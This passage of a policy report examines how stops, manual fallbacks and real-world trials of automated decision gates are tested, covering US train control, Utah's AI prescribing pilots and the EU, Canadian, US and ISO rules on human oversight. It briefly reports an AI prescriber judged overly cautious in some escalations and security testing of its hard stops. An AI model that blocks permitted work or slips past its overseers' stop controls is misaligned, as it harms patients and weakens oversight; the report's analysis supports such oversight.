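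In September 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) described seven collisions since February 2024 that appeared to involve failures to follow restricted-speed rules or related signals. Five happened at 20 mph or less. One, in December 2025, injured passengers and crew. FRA's preliminary investigations found that overreliance on PTC was often among the causes, along with distraction and poor visibility. The advisory's list of collisions does not show which trains were in Restricted Mode.

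These collisions also weaken the case for relying on restricted speed after the first 24 hours of an outage. Trains would be slower, but crews would have to judge their stopping distance without PTC, perhaps after years of PTC enforcing the limits. FRA found too little realistic testing of whether crews can stop within half their range of vision. It recommended tests in which one train follows another into an occupied section, with a review of speed records and video from the locomotive where practicable. Railroads should run these tests before crews have to depend on this skill in an outage.

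### Was the demonstration worth the delay?

Congress required PTC in 2008, with a deadline at the end of 2015. It later extended the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems*, one condition for the largest railroads and Amtrak was having PTC in operation, or at least in demonstration, on most of their territories or route miles.

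After years of slow progress, PTC was active on only 12% of freight railroads' tracks in late 2016, according to METRO Magazine's *Latest PTC implementation progress report shows uneven progress* (2016). By June 30, 2020, PTC was in demonstration or full operation on 98.8% of the required 57,537 miles (METRO Magazine, 2020).

The programme was also expensive. Trains' *Federal Railroad Administration publishes PTC updates for the second quarter* (2019) reports that almost $2.6 billion in federal grants and loans covered nearly 18% of the industry's estimated initial costs. That implies a total of about $14.5 billion, or $250,000 per mile. Most of this probably paid for equipment and installation, which railroads would have needed even without a demonstration.

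The demonstration probably also caused only a small part of the delay. In 2016 most freight tracks did not yet have active PTC. Once a demonstration began, trains on that line ran with PTC, so passengers could get much of the protection before certification. A long demonstration therefore did much less harm than a long wait for equipment.

FRA does not seem to have published a count of the faults that demonstrations caught, so it is hard to know how many accidents or outages they prevented. The demonstrations were probably most useful for finding problems between railroads' systems. Many trains run on another company's tracks, and their equipment has to work with that company's system. At the end of March 2020, railroads had achieved this in only 48.5% of 229 such relationships, METRO Magazine reported. That left about 118 to complete in the last nine months, although some may have been waiting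 for installation rather than facing a technical fault.

The demonstration was still a good requirement. It tested the system with ordinary crews and real traffic while block signals and older rules remained available, and it made certification depend on evidence. The 2023 outages suggest that FRA should also have required a deliberate back-office failure during a busy period, with a timed restart. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) already required railroads to have a plan for restoring PTC communications after an interruption, and the demonstration would have been a good time to test it.

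## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes medicine

Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe medicine on real cases while older safeguards remain in place, much as US railroads had to demonstrate positive train control (PTC). Physicians check every decision at first and fewer later.

A prescription is a gate because a pharmacist generally cannot supply a prescription medicine without one. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. In Utah, an AI can now decide whether to prescribe some medicines.

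### How the sandbox works

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a "regulatory sandbox", which suspends particular rules for a company during a supervised trial. Utah negotiates a separate agreement with each company, unlike the European Union, which has general rules for real-world tests of AI. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency regulating the industry must also agree to suspend the rules. For these trials, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

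In the first pilot, which opened to patients in January 2026, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the state and Doctronic signed it in October 2025. The licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorize renewals, as long as the company follows the agreed procedures, but patients can still sue. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

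A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the photo against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The AI then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may renew about 190 common medicines but may not start a new treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances.

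A later pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further by letting the AI write first prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes the one-year trial, in which Nolla Health's system prescribes only acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. The AI has to judge whether the patient has acne, whereas a clinician has already made the diagnosis when a patient renews a blood-pressure medicine. But a week's delay in treating acne usually does little harm, so this gate can fail closed, while someone who runs out of a heart medicine may not be able to wait.

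### Three stages of review

Both pilots reduce physicians' involvement stage by stage, as does a pilot that Utah approved before Nolla's, in which Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the stages for Nolla.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Legion (psychiatric renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|---|
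| A physician approves each prescription before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | Weekly sample |

The first stage is a supervised trial, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the physician may find the mistake only after the patient has taken the medicine, so moving from the first stage to the second is the most important decision in each pilot.

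Some published accounts of Doctronic's stages differ from the agreement. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, refers to 250 reviews for each class of drug, whereas the agreement refers to the first 250 patients. With 250 patients and about 190 medicines, each medicine would come up only once or twice on average, and the rarer ones might not come up at all. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement calls for a review of every case.

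### What the agreements require

Doctronic's agreement is much more detailed about reviewing decisions than about stopping the AI:

| Subject | Doctronic's agreement |
|---|---|
| Error limit | Lists measures such as agreement with physicians, but sets no figures |
| Cases for a physician | Complex cases, conflicting information and possible complications go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one |
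| Stopping | Either side may end the agreement at any time, but there is no deadline for halting the software and no procedure for a temporary suspension |
| Incident reports | Monthly reports, plus any complaint or harm the company learns of, with no separate deadline for serious cases |
| Patients already treated | No procedure for contacting them after a stop |

Legion's pilot shows that the state can set a numerical limit. The Utah Department of Commerce, the office's parent department, requires physicians to agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. These thresholds are not very strict. The AI would pass with four disagreements in the first 250 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%, and with nine in the next 1,000, which is compatible with about 1.6%.

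The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its AI. It also provides for mandatory reports and for outside auditors vetted by the office. Nolla must maintain reasonable server capacity to keep its data systems available, and check that nobody has tampered with its software. Doctronic has the same two duties. Extra capacity makes an outage less likely, but testing is still needed to show what happens to patients during one.

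The office's director can amend Doctronic's safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, but all parties must sign a change to Nolla's. A drill for Nolla should therefore measure how long it takes to make an urgent change, such as adding a screening question.

### What 100 or 500 clean reviews prove

If physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule from the first section. If they find none in 500, the bound falls to 0.6%. For Doctronic, 250 cases without errors would give a bound of 1.2%, and 1,250 would give 0.24%. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error and that later cases resemble the earlier ones.

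The first assumption is doubtful because reviewers get tired and tend to trust a system that is usually right. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, warned Utah's medical board about this "automation bias". If reviewers catch only half the errors, the bounds double, to 6% after 100 clean cases and 1.2% after 500.

Some errors may escape every reviewer because Doctronic's AI gathers the medical history that the physician reads. If the AI fails to ask about a symptom, the record may look complete and the patient may seem well. Even 10,000 reviews would then reveal little, because each would start from a history with the same gap.

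The reviews would be much more informative if physicians decided each case before seeing the AI's recommendation and interviewed the patient themselves in a random sample of cases. The state could also add fictitious cases with known errors to the physicians' queue. If physicians caught 20 of 25 planted errors, testers could estimate that physicians miss about one error in five, though the estimate would be rough with so few cases.

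The second assumption fails if the patients change. The first people to try an AI prescriber may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than later patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges an unknown bias in who chooses to use Doctronic. Rare cases are also easy to miss in a small trial. If one patient in 500 has another skin disease that looks like acne, there is an 82% chance that none of Nolla's first 100 patients has it, and a 37% chance that none of the first 500 does.

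The assumption also fails if the AI changes. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the AI regularly and feed clinical outcomes back into its training. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications after reviewers found it too cautious. This may well help patients, but it also allows more mistakes through the gate. The count of clean cases should therefore start again.

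The final stage is better suited to tracking a common problem than to finding a rare one. If Doctronic processes 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are wrong, a physician who checks 5% of them has a 61% chance of seeing no errors that month. Checking 10% reduces this to 37%. Under the agreement, a second AI also judges every patient interaction, which could direct physicians to suspicious cases. But the second AI will miss any error that both AIs are prone to make, much as NATS's backup failed on the same flight plan as its primary system.

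### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, based on what the AI had gathered.

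At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. Those 22 would not necessarily be dangerous, because a physician may only have wanted more information. But the first physician's 91% agreement rate is well below the 98% that the state requires of Legion, and the 97% rate of agreement by at least one physician would also fall short. Doctronic's agreement sets no required rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether its AI is passing.

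The 97% is also biased in the AI's favor, because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also send the second physician some cases the first had approved, without revealing the first decision. In about 6% of recommended renewals, the second physician accepted what the first had questioned. If qualified reviewers differ that often, their agreement with the AI cannot establish an error rate of 0.6%. The state would need a stricter standard for judging disputed cases, such as a panel that examines the full medical record, or evidence of what happened to the patients.

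The AI did not approve the other 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with its caution in 69% of clinical escalations and called the rest overly cautious. An unnecessary escalation causes only a short delay if a physician is available quickly, but it is more serious if the patient has two days of pills left and nobody answers.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to a status report on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The disagreements it had seen ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly encouraging, but physicians were approving every renewal, so the safety record reflects their work as well as the AI's. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review.

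Outside security researchers also tested the system and found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances without authorization. Results from ordinary patients cannot confirm that the hard stops work, because almost none of these patients will try to deceive the AI. Testers need to attack the system again after each update. They should also send a forbidden prescription directly to the last step before the pharmacy, to check that the hard stop works even when the AI has been fooled.

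### The call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board, which advises the state, had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The 11 members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

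The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next stage, and that the state can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The first argument was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it will no longer apply once prescriptions go out before a physician has seen them. The second is hard to assess without numerical benchmarks.

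The board's concerns still influenced the office's May memorandum, which proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine, from Doctronic's list. It also proposed regular physician visits for patients on several other medicines, and screening questions before each renewal of certain blood thinners, with any worrying answer going to a physician. Experts had identified these risks by reviewing each drug, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. Such a review can identify dangers too rare to appear in 250 cases.

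The memorandum also discusses medical information the AI may lack. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but a full medical record may also include laboratory results, blood pressure and a new diagnosis. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of somebody renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while the AI cannot. The office decided not to require full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any patients decline both.

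Its main reason was that clinicians in ordinary care often have little information too. Telehealth clinicians renew prescriptions for strangers, and busy practices approve refills from a queue without much individual review. It is fair to compare the AI with ordinary care rather than with perfection, but nobody appears to have measured how often physicians make mistakes on the same requests. A trial that sent half of the requests to the AI and half to ordinary clinicians, then followed both groups of patients, would be much more informative than agreement rates.

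Doctronic emphasizes the harm of doing nothing. Matt Pavelle, its other founder, says that 125,000 people in the US die preventable deaths each year because patients don't take their medicines, and that difficulty getting prescriptions filled accounts for about 30% of the problem. That 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, whom a faster renewal would not help. The state considers better access a plausible benefit, particularly in rural areas, but did not yet have robust evidence of it as of its spring status report. Patients and others had mentioned round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

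The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It also wants a system for reporting near misses. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that AI prescribing is acceptable in principle, but that the AI should meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians. Patient advocates appear to have published much less about the pilots than physicians have, although patients bear the risk of both a bad renewal and a missed one.

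The memorandum also led to a dispute about liability. Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot. Nolla's later agreement forbids such disclaimers, so the state applied a lesson from Doctronic's pilot to a later one.

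### Stopping the AI and restoring it

Reviewing prescriptions shows whether the AI's decisions are right, but not how long it takes to halt the system or what happens to patients while it is down. None of the review stages in Doctronic's agreement tests either of these.

Ending the agreement is a legal stop control. Once Doctronic receives notice, it loses its protection from enforcement, which gives it a strong reason to switch the AI off. But the company operates the software, and a notice emailed on a Friday evening may go unread until Monday. A drill should measure the time from the state's decision to the last prescription that reaches a pharmacy.

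The drill should also follow requests already in progress. Some patients will be answering the AI's questions, some renewals will be waiting at a pharmacy, and other patients will already have the medicine. If the AI issues 30 renewals a day and each lasts 90 days, up to 2,700 patients could have a current supply from it when somebody discovers a fault. Doctronic must log every decision point, so staff should be able to find the affected patients. The drill should test whether they can produce the list within a few hours, reach the patients at greatest risk first, and avoid frightening others into abandoning a medicine they need.

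Testers should also cut off the AI's sources of information. If Surescripts stops responding, Doctronic's AI should hold the request or pass it to a physician, because it can no longer check whether another clinician has changed the dose. A slow or incomplete response is a harder test, because the AI might take missing records to mean that the patient takes no other medicines.

The manual fallback weakens as the pilot advances. In the first stage, physicians review every renewal, so they could take over with little warning. In the final stage, they would review only 50 to 100 renewals a month if the total were 1,000. If the AI then failed, the same physicians would face 10 to 20 times their usual number of cases. Doctronic's network of more than 100 physicians in Utah who offer video visits may be enough, but only if they are available and trained for the program.

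Utah pharmacists are another fallback, because state rules let them supply an emergency refill of a medicine that the patient is currently using and the pharmacy has on file, unless it is a controlled substance. The refill can last 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed. This could protect most Doctronic patients during an outage, provided the pharmacies know that the AI is down. A realistic exercise would switch the AI off for a day, send test patients with almost no pills left to several pharmacies, and count how many leave with their medicine.

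After a long outage, engineers should restart the AI with the pending requests in its queue. Some of the waiting patients will have received an emergency refill or seen a physician by then, so the AI must check their pharmacy records again before it approves anything. Otherwise it could renew a prescription that a physician changed during the outage.

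## What the EU AI Act and other rules require of stops, fallbacks and trials

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system. It contains much less about testing that stop, working without the system or returning it to service. An international specification and rules for the Canadian and US governments also have gaps.

The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so Britain's flight-plan system would fall outside it. Its high-risk category includes stand-alone systems in fields such as migration, employment and essential services, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An AI prescriber like those in Utah would probably fall into the second group.

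### Halting in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's human oversight provision, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice faults, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The builder has to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

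Article 14 does not define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching it. Suppose an AI decides applications for housing benefit. If it halts with every application on hold, no public money is lost, but some applicants may be unable to pay their rent. Provisionally approving every application would let them pay, but the agency may never recover money sent to people who did not qualify. Testers cannot judge whether the stop worked until somebody has decided which state counts as safe and how quickly the system must reach it.

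The Act divides the work between the builder, which it calls the "provider", and the organization that uses the system, the "deployer":

| Subject | Builder | User |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control | Builds it in where technically feasible, or specifies measures for the user to take | Carries out the measures meant for it |
| Overseers | Designs the system so that they can understand, override and stop it | Chooses competent people and gives them training, authority and support |
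| Faults | Makes the system as resilient as possible | Monitors it, and suspends use if it may endanger people |
| Real-world trial | Writes the plan, seeks approval, reports serious incidents and is liable for damage | Helps to oversee the trial under an agreement with the builder |

This division does not clearly assign responsibility for a manual fallback. The builder knows how the system can fail, but only the user knows how many trained staff will be available on a public holiday. Neither has an explicit duty to measure how many cases those staff can handle, which was the figure that mattered most when NATS had to enter flight plans by hand.

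### Backups and the duty to test

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this, so a builder may choose another. A builder could also install a backup identical to the main system, like the one that failed at NATS.

The Act does not specify a test for the stop button, but Article 9 implies one. It requires builders to test whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, using measures and thresholds set in advance. A builder could, for example, require the system to halt within one minute in at least 99% of attempts. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

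Even 300 successful attempts in the builder's laboratory would reveal little about a user's own installation, which may have more servers, a different login system or staff who have never seen the button. The user should therefore repeat a smaller version of the test after installation and after each major change.

Outside assessors will examine the evidence for only some systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, notes that biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems that may need an outside assessment body. Builders of other stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. For AI in regulated products, the relevant product law determines whether an outside body takes part.

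A company that turns somebody else's AI into a high-risk system takes over the builder's duties. The amendments will also require the original builder to tell that company about known limitations and failure modes, and to give it technical access for testing. This could prevent a problem like the one at NATS, where only the manufacturer understood how two systems interacted. But the requirement does not apply if the original builder clearly specified that nobody should turn its AI into a high-risk system.

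### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet, because the amendments postponed them from their original date of August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were postponed partly because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities.

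Many existing systems will be exempt even after those dates. A builder that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that sold a single loan-approval system in November 2027 could sell copies for years without a stop button. It might hesitate to add one later, in case regulators treated this as a significant change and applied all the requirements. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which would include many gates that enforce the law.

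Article 60, which covers real-world trials, came into effect earlier, on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A builder can therefore run a trial on real people at least 16 months before Article 14 requires its system to have a stop button. Until then, trial participants depend on the safeguards in Article 60.

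### Trials on real people

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out these safeguards for trials outside a regulatory sandbox. The builder must submit a plan to the national authority that supervises AI products. The plan covers the trial's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The Commission is to specify the details, which would be a good opportunity to require a timed stop and a restart with cases waiting.

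If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the trial plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. As with US gun checks, the most complicated cases are the most likely to miss the deadline. An authority with too few experts could approve a dangerous trial by not reading the plan in time. It would be better to approve trials automatically only if a person confirms every decision before it takes effect.

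A trial may last six months, and the builder can extend it by up to six more by notifying the authority and explaining why. If the builder tested the stop every week for a full year and it worked all 52 times, its failure rate could still be about one in 18.

Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement trials can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the trial nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the builder must delete their personal data afterwards.

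Consent protects participants but makes the results less representative. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 200 applications are fraudulent. If half of the honest applicants agree to take part but only a tenth of the fraudulent ones do, the trial includes 4,900 honest applications and 20 fraudulent ones. Even if the AI catches all 20, it could miss up to about one in seven fraudulent applications. The builder should therefore add invented fraudulent applications, which need nobody's consent.

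Under Article 60, qualified people with the authority to act must oversee the trial and be able to "effectively" reverse and disregard the AI's decisions. The reversal requirement is probably the article's strongest protection. It also rules out some trials, since cancelling a prescription does not undo the effects of a pill the patient has already taken. Changing a decision in the database may not be enough either. If the AI wrongly refuses a benefit and the applicant is evicted, a later payment will not restore the home. Testers should reverse a sample of decisions during the trial and measure how long the money, permit or record takes to reach the person affected.

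The amendments extended Article 60 to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. They also added Article 60a, under which countries may allow trials of AI in other products, such as aircraft and trains. Builders must agree on a plan with the authority and cannot treat its silence as approval. Article 60a borrows a list of safeguards from Article 60 but leaves out the condition that decisions be reversible. This omission may be unavoidable, because nobody can reverse an AI system's decision not to brake a train. Without that condition, a tested stop and a safe fallback are more important in these trials than in those under Article 60, but Article 60a does not explicitly require builders to test either one.

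### Who can suspend a trial

After a serious incident, the builder must immediately reduce the danger. If it cannot, it must either suspend the trial until it has done so or end the trial. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the trial ends this way.

This order of steps lets a builder try a repair while the system is still making decisions. That is reasonable if the cause is obvious and the repair is simple, but it made matters worse at Knight Capital. A safer plan would set a short time limit, such as ten minutes, after which staff must stop the system whether or not they have found the cause.

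Article 76 lets national authorities themselves suspend or end a trial, or demand changes to it, if they learn of a serious incident or have reason to think the trial does not meet the conditions. They must explain their decision and how the builder can challenge it. They still depend on the builder or user to switch the system off, and Article 76 sets no deadline in minutes or hours.

National authorities can also carry out unannounced inspections, remotely or on site. During one, an inspector could ask the staff on duty to show that they know how to stop the system, using a copy that handles no real cases. This would be better evidence than a written procedure, because the staff would have no time to prepare.

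### Canada's plans for unavailable systems

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs systems that make or assist federal administrative decisions. It covers simple coded rules as well as AI, so it applies to more kinds of gate than the EU Act does. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* notes that the directive was amended on June 24, 2025.

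The April 2023 version sorted systems into four levels according to how serious and lasting their effects were. Above the lowest levels, departments needed recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case a system became unavailable. This addressed outages more directly than Article 15 of the EU AI Act does. But it did not explicitly require departments to test the plans, so a department could comply with one that was out of date.

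At the higher levels, a person had to make the final decision. For all but the lowest-level systems, departments also had to either have experts review the system and publish the review or a summary before launch, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The reviewers could come from a university, another government body or a contractor. They did not have to watch the system being stopped or restarted, though a good reviewer might ask to.

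Another provision, unusually useful for investigating failures, required departments to keep every released version of the proprietary software they used. The government also had to retain the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it. In Britain, rerunning the 2018 flight-plan software showed that a later rewrite had removed an important check. A department that has kept its old versions can make the same comparison before a new one goes live.

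### The US memorandum and its waivers

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets minimum practices for federal agencies' own use of AI. It excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules and those used for national security.

The minimum practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If they cannot see a vendor's code, they may query the AI and study its answers. Like the physicians' reviews in Utah, this tests the AI's decisions but not the stop or the fallback.

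Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, "when practicable", a fail-safe that limits serious harm. They had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices, and must "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that does not comply. This duty to stop is clear, but it depends on whether the practices are documented as well as on whether the AI is dangerous. The memorandum does not require agencies to keep enough trained staff to take over.

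An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. The second ground rewards agencies for not keeping a manual fallback, since an agency that has dismissed the people who used to make the decisions can truthfully argue that stopping the AI would halt its work. A waiver on this ground should include a date by which the agency will have a working fallback.

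The memorandum also exempts limited pilots from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer approves them, although agencies must still follow the practices where practicable and let people choose whether to take part where possible. The EU, by contrast, adds safeguards during trials. The exemption makes it easier to try new ideas, but a pilot is also when staff know least about how a system fails. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that the greater discretion M-25-21 gives agencies makes consistent implementation harder.

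### An international specification for handing over control

TS 8200 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, deals directly with the control of automated AI systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It describes how a controller, either a person or another system, can observe an AI system, influence it and transfer control. It also covers the transfer process, the resources it takes, uncertainty during the transfer, and ways to verify and validate control.

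Specifying and testing the handover is better than requiring only a stop button. Suppose a gate receives 200 cases an hour, and staff need 15 minutes after it stops to open the case files and start work. Fifty cases will arrive before anyone can decide them. Some earlier cases may also be half finished, so the gate and a member of staff might both decide the same case, or neither might decide it.

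A handover test should record who controls each case at every moment, both when staff take over from the gate and when the gate resumes. The second transfer should be tested as carefully as the first, because the gate could overwrite decisions that staff made in the meantime. The same risk applies to Utah's renewals.

### What the four texts require

| Text | A stop must exist | Someone must test it | Someone must test recovery | An outsider must check the evidence |
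|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, where appropriate and proportionate | Indirectly, through the general duty to test compliance | No explicit duty | For some products and biometric systems |
| Canada's directive (2023 version) | No explicit duty, but people must be able to intervene when appropriate | No explicit duty | No, although some systems need recovery plans | Often, but the reviewer may work elsewhere in government |
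| M-25-21 | A fail-safe when practicable | No explicit duty | No | No, the reviewer works for the agency |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary guidance on control | Its scope includes verification and validation | Its scope does not name recovery after an outage | Not unless a law or contract requires it |

The largest gap is recovery, because none of these texts requires anyone to test restarting a system with a realistic backlog. European trading rules are stricter about stops and require firms to test their kill functionality every year. The simplest improvement would be a similar annual drill for high-risk gates, in which the user stops the gate, works without it for several hours and then restores it. An outside observer could record the times and the number of lost or repeated decisions.

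### Is human oversight only nominal?

Critics doubt that people really control the systems they officially oversee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that people meant to make the final decision may just "rubber-stamp" the AI's suggestions. Physicians had warned about this automation bias in Utah. A single reviewer for a gate that handles 200 cases an hour has 18 seconds for each, barely enough to read a name and a recommendation.

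Article 14 requires builders to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the AI's output, but awareness does little to help reviewers who lack time. Comparing the AI's error rate with how often reviewers change its decisions can show whether review is only nominal. If an independent check finds that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, while reviewers change only 0.1% of its decisions, they are catching at most one error in 20.

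The Act has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, border control and asylum. If each reviewer misses one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only one in 25. But the second check adds little if the second reviewer can see the first's approval and tends to agree with it.

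Financial regulators raised similar doubts in 2026. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, on how hard it is to identify a responsible party or exercise "meaningful human control" once firms delegate decisions to AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, considered overall accountability more important.

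One reply to the critics, then, is that a firm can remain accountable without reviewing every case. A named manager could set limits on the gate, examine samples of its decisions and stop it when the results get worse. That is often a better use of people's time than asking them to approve thousands of decisions they cannot examine properly. Most of Article 14 allows this, because it requires that people be able to intervene but generally not that they approve each case.

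Overall accountability is less help to a person the gate wrongly refuses. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Reviewing only disputed cases takes far less time than reviewing every case, but it will rarely reveal wrongful approvals, so the manager still needs to review random samples.

A harder objection is that accountability requires knowledge and control, and the manager may have neither. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm may not know about risks that arose when other companies built or adapted its AI, and that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether somebody could have foreseen it and taken precautions. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, but give developers and integrators a share based on what each knew and controlled.

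Testing the stop and the fallback answers part of this objection. Even a manager who cannot foresee which mistake an AI will make can foresee that it will eventually make a serious one. Regulators can therefore hold the manager responsible for knowing how long the gate takes to stop, how many cases staff can handle without it, and when they last practiced doing so.

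## Research prototypes of gates for AI decisions and AI agents

The EU AI Act and similar rules leave builders to decide how a gate should combine its checks and when it should hand a case to a person. Several research proposals from 2025 and 2026 answer these questions in detail. Researchers tested most of these proposals on invented cases, past decisions or simulated machinery, and none on live decisions.

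| Proposal | What researchers measured | What exists only as a design |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance contracts | How a gate judges invented actions by AI agents | Use in medicine, industry and courts |
| Reddit's moderation gate | How many past decisions it would automate, and how many of those an AI auditor would reject | Live use |
| AI supervisor of a chemical plant | Simulated runs with and without the safety checks | Most of the stronger safeguards that the results called for |
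| Right-to-override for city systems | The effects of fallbacks in simulated power, heating and traffic systems | The rules on who may stop a system and for how long |
| Machine-readable deployment authorisation | Nothing | The scores, certificates and revocation process |

### When every check must pass

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for deciding before each important action whether an AI agent still has the authority to take it. The mandatory checks include whether the action is within the agent's limits, whether its information is current and whether a qualified reviewer is available in time. Each check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every applicable check passes. For example, an agent preparing a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines must refresh the list and then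 get a clinician's approval, which lapses if the order changes afterwards.

Many filters instead add up risk scores. Zabolotnii takes an example from a software vendor's documentation, in which a filter quarantines a message if a weighted average of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. The weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Suppose the filter considers it 85% likely that a message is trying to obtain a password, and sees no sign of the other two risks. The score is

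0.45 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.38

so the message goes through without even a human review. The table compares this with a gate that requires each risk to be below 0.5:

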